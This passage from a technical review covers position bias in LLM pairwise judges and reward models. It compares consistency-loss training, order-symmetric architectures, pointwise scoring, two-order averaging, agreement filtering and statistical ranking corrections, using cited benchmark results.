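Accuracy on the ordinary tests didn't suffer, but the improvement in the last row came mostly from the model predicting fewer contradictions. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of pairs that received a contradiction verdict in at least one order, and this fell from about 22% to 5% when the caption pairs were added. The contradictions the model still predicted were hardly more consistent. Li and colleagues note that without any labels, their penalties can push every prediction to neutral. A judge that is allowed to call ties could avoid the penalty in the same way, by calling every pair a tie.

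This experiment can't show whether mirrored data alone would have been enough, because the mirrored pairs had no labels and entered training only through the penalty. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, come closer to a test. Their models decided whether two sentences are paraphrases, so the label stays the same after a swap, and every model, including the baseline, trained on both orders. The penalty was λ times a standard measure of the distance between the two output distributions, either the Kullback-Leibler (KL) or the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. They raised λ from 0 to 100 during training. These are the results for BERT on three datasets, averaged over four runs:

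| Penalty | QQP: labels changed / accuracy | PAWS: labels changed / accuracy | MRPC: labels changed / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% / 89.5% | 4.0% / 91.1% | 8.9% / 78.3% |
| JS | 1.1% / 89.7% | 1.9% / 90.5% | 3.1% / 76.6% |
| KL | 0.7% / 87.1% | 1.9% / 88.0% | 2.3% / 73.0% |

So mirrored training data was not enough, even on a much simpler task than judging. The penalty removed between half and four fifths of the remaining changes but lowered accuracy somewhat. Kumar and Joshi describe the drop in accuracy as not significant, but the KL version lost 2.4 points on QQP, or about 870 of 36,384 test pairs, which is hard to dismiss.

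They were surprised that KL gave more consistency than JS. One likely reason is that JS is about a quarter as large as KL when two distributions are close, so the same λ gives a weaker penalty. That would also explain why JS reduced accuracy less. Both measures compare probabilities, so their effect on the offset weakens as the model becomes confident, unlike that of the squared log-odds version.

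Similar penalties have since appeared in models that compare answers. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) trains a model to output the difference in quality between two answers. It adds one penalty for the reversed pair and another for preferring an answer to an identical copy of itself. The second penalty targets the offset directly, but it would not catch a judge that favours one slot only when the answers differ. *PEAR* (2026), a pairwise judge of translations, uses the squared form given above alongside a loss on the difference between human scores.

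A consistency loss adds little computation to swap augmentation if both orders of a pair are already in the same batch, and the trained judge needs only one call per pair. The loss suits judges that output a probability or score directly. For judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, J1's consistency reward serves a similar purpose.

### Symmetry by construction

The General Preference Model makes order dependence impossible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, have a language model read the prompt with one answer at a time and turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A fixed formula then compares the embeddings. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, and the score for *a* over *b* is

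a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Exchanging *a* and *b* reverses the sign of the score. Suppose *a* has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and *b* has (0.6, 0.8). The score for *a* over *b* is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the score for *b* over *a* is −0.28. The training loss divides scores by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid, which gives a 94% chance that *a* wins and a 6% chance that *b* wins. The two chances always add up to exactly 100%, even without swapped copies in the training data. With larger embeddings, the score is a sum of several such terms, weighted according to the prompt.

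If the second number is the same constant for every answer, the formula reduces to a difference between two rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model. That model is already antisymmetric, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) also notes. (That paper's term "order consistency" refers to ranking answers correctly, not to the order in which they are presented.) Letting the second number vary allows the General Preference Model to represent cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On small datasets of such cycles, it was right on 100% of comparisons, against 50–63% for Bradley-Terry reward models, although the test reused answers from training in new pairings. On RewardBench, it scored 82.3% against Bradley-Terry's 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

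Zhang and colleagues motivate the design by arguing that shuffling the answers during training leaves the output of ordinary pair models "still highly asymmetric". They give no measurement or citation for this, and they compare their model only with Bradley-Terry reward models, which don't depend on order either. Other evidence supports a weaker claim, that how much asymmetry remains depends on the judge and the test. J1's judge, trained on one random order per pair, still flipped on 36.7% of PPE pairs. But *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that Rubric-ARM, also trained on shuffled orders, stayed stable when the test order changed.

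The drawback of this guarantee is that the model never processes the two answers together, so it can't detect that they disagree about a date, for example, and check which one is right. The paper's experiments include no pairwise judge, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost.

*Set-LLM* (2025) keeps both texts in one input but replaces the model's usual position encoding and causal mask with versions that treat the options as an unordered set. The output is then provably identical for every order. A judge built this way couldn't reply "first", because that would refer to a different answer after the swap. Each answer would need a label that stays with it when the order changes, and the judge might then favour one label. The method also requires changing the model's internals, so people who use a commercial judge through a provider can't apply it.

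### Scoring each answer separately

The more common way to remove the effect of answer order is to use a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise version of J1 on the same 22,000 pairs as the pairwise versions. It reads one answer, reasons in writing, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. The training data only labeled which answer in each pair was better, without scores, so training rewarded the judge if it scored the better answer higher.

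The table shows results on PPE Correctness. For pairwise judges, "right" and "wrong" mean that the verdict was right or wrong in both orders. The last column gives the accuracy if a coin toss settles every tie or flip.

| Judge | Right | Wrong | Tie or flip | Right after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 8 billion | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise with consistency reward, 8 billion | 43.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
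| Pointwise, 70 billion | 65.0% | 21.3% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| Pairwise, both orders, 70 billion | 61.2% | 16.9% | 21.9% | 72.2% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge is better on position-consistent accuracy, and at 8 billion parameters it leads by almost ten points. But its rate of wrong verdicts is also 9.4 points higher, because it decides many more pairs than the pairwise judge and the additional verdicts are right only about half the time. If a coin toss settles the pairs each judge leaves undecided, the two are equally accurate. On JudgeBench, the smaller pointwise judge still leads by about three points on this measure, but that is only about 11 pairs, and the larger one is two points behind.

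On PPE's other half, which uses human preferences, pointwise judging did worse than pairwise judging. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 54.9% pointwise and 60.3% pairwise, and the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 50.6% and 66.3%. Ties explain part of the gap because they count as errors.

A pointwise judge cannot compare one answer with another. Two solutions to a maths problem may agree until the fourth line, and a judge that sees both can use the point where they diverge to find the mistake. A pointwise judge has to find it from one solution alone, and it also has to keep its scale steady from one answer to the next. Consistent with this, Whitehouse and colleagues found a wider gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers when a pairwise judge scored both than when a pointwise judge did.

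Averaging many scores recovers most of the loss. With 32 scores per answer, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge reached 65.1% on human preferences and 74.8% on PPE Correctness. The pairwise version reached 67.0% and 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts. Averages rarely tie, and they smooth out noise in individual scores. But scoring ten answers 32 times takes 320 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. The 32-score method takes fewer calls only when there are more than 33 answers.

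The order of the score options can also affect pointwise judges. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, judges that chose a score from a written list favoured certain positions in it, and the favoured positions varied by judge. Balancing the list order improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the most biased judges. This bias applies to both answers alike, so it doesn't favour either, but it can push their scores together and cause ties.

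### Running the judge in both orders

Two-order judging needs no training, so it is the easiest method to try. If the judge outputs probabilities, the log-odds of naming *a* are s + o when *a* comes first and s − o when it comes second. Their average is

[(s + o) + (s − o)] / 2 = s.

Averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels the offset exactly, even if it differs from pair to pair. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.3 and an offset of 0.5, the verdict flipped when the order changed, but the average log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a 57% probability for *a*, a slight preference. Calling the pair a tie, as *From Generation to Judgment* describes, would discard that preference.

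The margin that remains after averaging over answer orders can still be wrong. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that this averages a model's preferences without correcting them, and that low disagreement does not guarantee accuracy.

Averaging the log-odds from both orders also works less well for judges that reason before giving a verdict. After the reasoning, such a judge puts almost all the probability on one answer, so its log-odds might be 8 in one order and −7 in the other. The average of 0.5 then depends on a small difference in size between two extreme numbers. Sampling several judgments in each order and counting the votes gives a better estimate, but takes more calls.

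*LLM-RankFusion* (2024) averages probabilities when it ranks search results. It also puts a worked example of a comparison into the prompt, shown in both orders, which made the model's choices between the two positions more balanced. A developer could try this cheaper method before paying for a second call.

**Keeping only the agreed verdicts.** Many judges return a verdict with no usable probability, so a common rule is to keep a verdict only if both orders agree. Training that lowers the flip rate reduces the number of pairs this rule discards. The table applies the rule to J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges.

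| Training | PPE: discarded per 1,000 pairs | PPE: calls per kept verdict | PPE: kept verdicts that are right | JudgeBench: discarded, of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 441 | 3.6 | 54% | 131 |
| Random single order | 367 | 3.2 | 61% | 115 |
| Both orders | 368 | 3.2 | 62% | 97 |
| Both orders with consistency reward | 287 | 2.8 | 62% | 91 |

Training on both answer orders reduces the number of discarded verdicts on JudgeBench but not on PPE. The benefit is clearer with supervised fine-tuning. In JudgeLM's experiment with 3,500 training pairs, adding swapped pairs would have cut the number of discarded pairs from about 1,330 to 1,060 out of 5,000.

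Filtering improves accuracy only modestly. The judge trained with the consistency reward is right on about 58% of PPE pairs in a single order and on 62% of those that survive the filter, a gain of about three points. Filtering requires twice as many calls and discards 29% of the pairs. It can discard far more when the judge has not had such training. Before building a benchmark, Feng and colleagues checked three models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that between 25% and 76% of judgments changed after a swap, including changes to or from a tie. They decided to query every pair twice.

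Discarding disagreements can also distort a ranking, because flips come mostly from close pairs, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* confirms. Suppose model X beats model Y in both orders on 40 prompts, loses in both on 20, and the verdict flips on another 40. If the flips are dropped, X wins 67% of the time. If each flip counts as half a win for each model, X wins 60%. The second figure is the better summary because the flips are evidence that the models are close.

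For rankings, judging each pair in both orders may not be worth the extra computation. *LCES* (2025) scores student essays by comparing them in pairs, and measures agreement with human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mistral-7B changed its verdict in 51.4% of comparisons when the essays were swapped, and correcting for position bias raised its agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 on one set of essays. The same correction slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's agreement, from 0.664 to 0.658. Each essay takes part in many comparisons, so some of the errors from order probably average out even without the correction.

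A developer could also save calls by running the second order only where a flip is likely. Shaik and colleagues try to predict flips from a judge's internal activations during the first run. If a judge flips on 20% of pairs, a perfect predictor would reduce the number of calls per pair from 2 to 1.2 on average. A real predictor would miss some flips and flag some pairs that wouldn't flip. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial judges don't usually give.

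### Correcting the ranking

Someone who only wants a leaderboard can leave the individual verdicts alone and estimate the position bias from all of them together. OSCAR, by Liu and colleagues, fits this model to each judge's verdicts:

log-odds of the first answer = γ × (quality of first − quality of second) + β + terms for length and model family.

Here β is the judge's lean towards the first slot and γ is its sensitivity to differences in quality. The fit needs a record of which answer came first, but not both orders of every pair.

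Leaving out the position-bias term β causes a biased judge's sensitivity to be underestimated. In one calculation, a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 and a β of 1 sees the better answer first in 40% of comparisons, and a fit without β estimates its sensitivity at 0.53. For a real judge, Llama-4-Scout, estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when Liu and colleagues included its position bias. The correction changed which three judges ranked last on three of four datasets, so it can affect which judges are dropped from a panel for low sensitivity.

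The correction can change the leaderboard too. On MT-Bench, a fit without β ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second among six models. Including β swapped only those two, which matched the order from 1,689 human votes, but the corrected scores predicted individual human votes only slightly better than the uncorrected ones. In simulations, OSCAR found the best of eight models in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 12 for the best version with a single correction. However, the simulated judges followed OSCAR's own formula, which gives each judge one constant lean, whereas a real judge's lean can vary from pair to pair.

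*DIAL* also models answer order, and combines judges' verdicts with a small number of human labels. Its results remained stable when the data included only 5% of the swapped copies, so a developer might need little more than one judge call per pair. They also remained stable when the researchers added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

No correction can help if a judge's verdicts carry no information about quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments when Liu and colleagues tested it on both orders of the same pairs. After they accounted for its position bias, its estimated sensitivity was zero.
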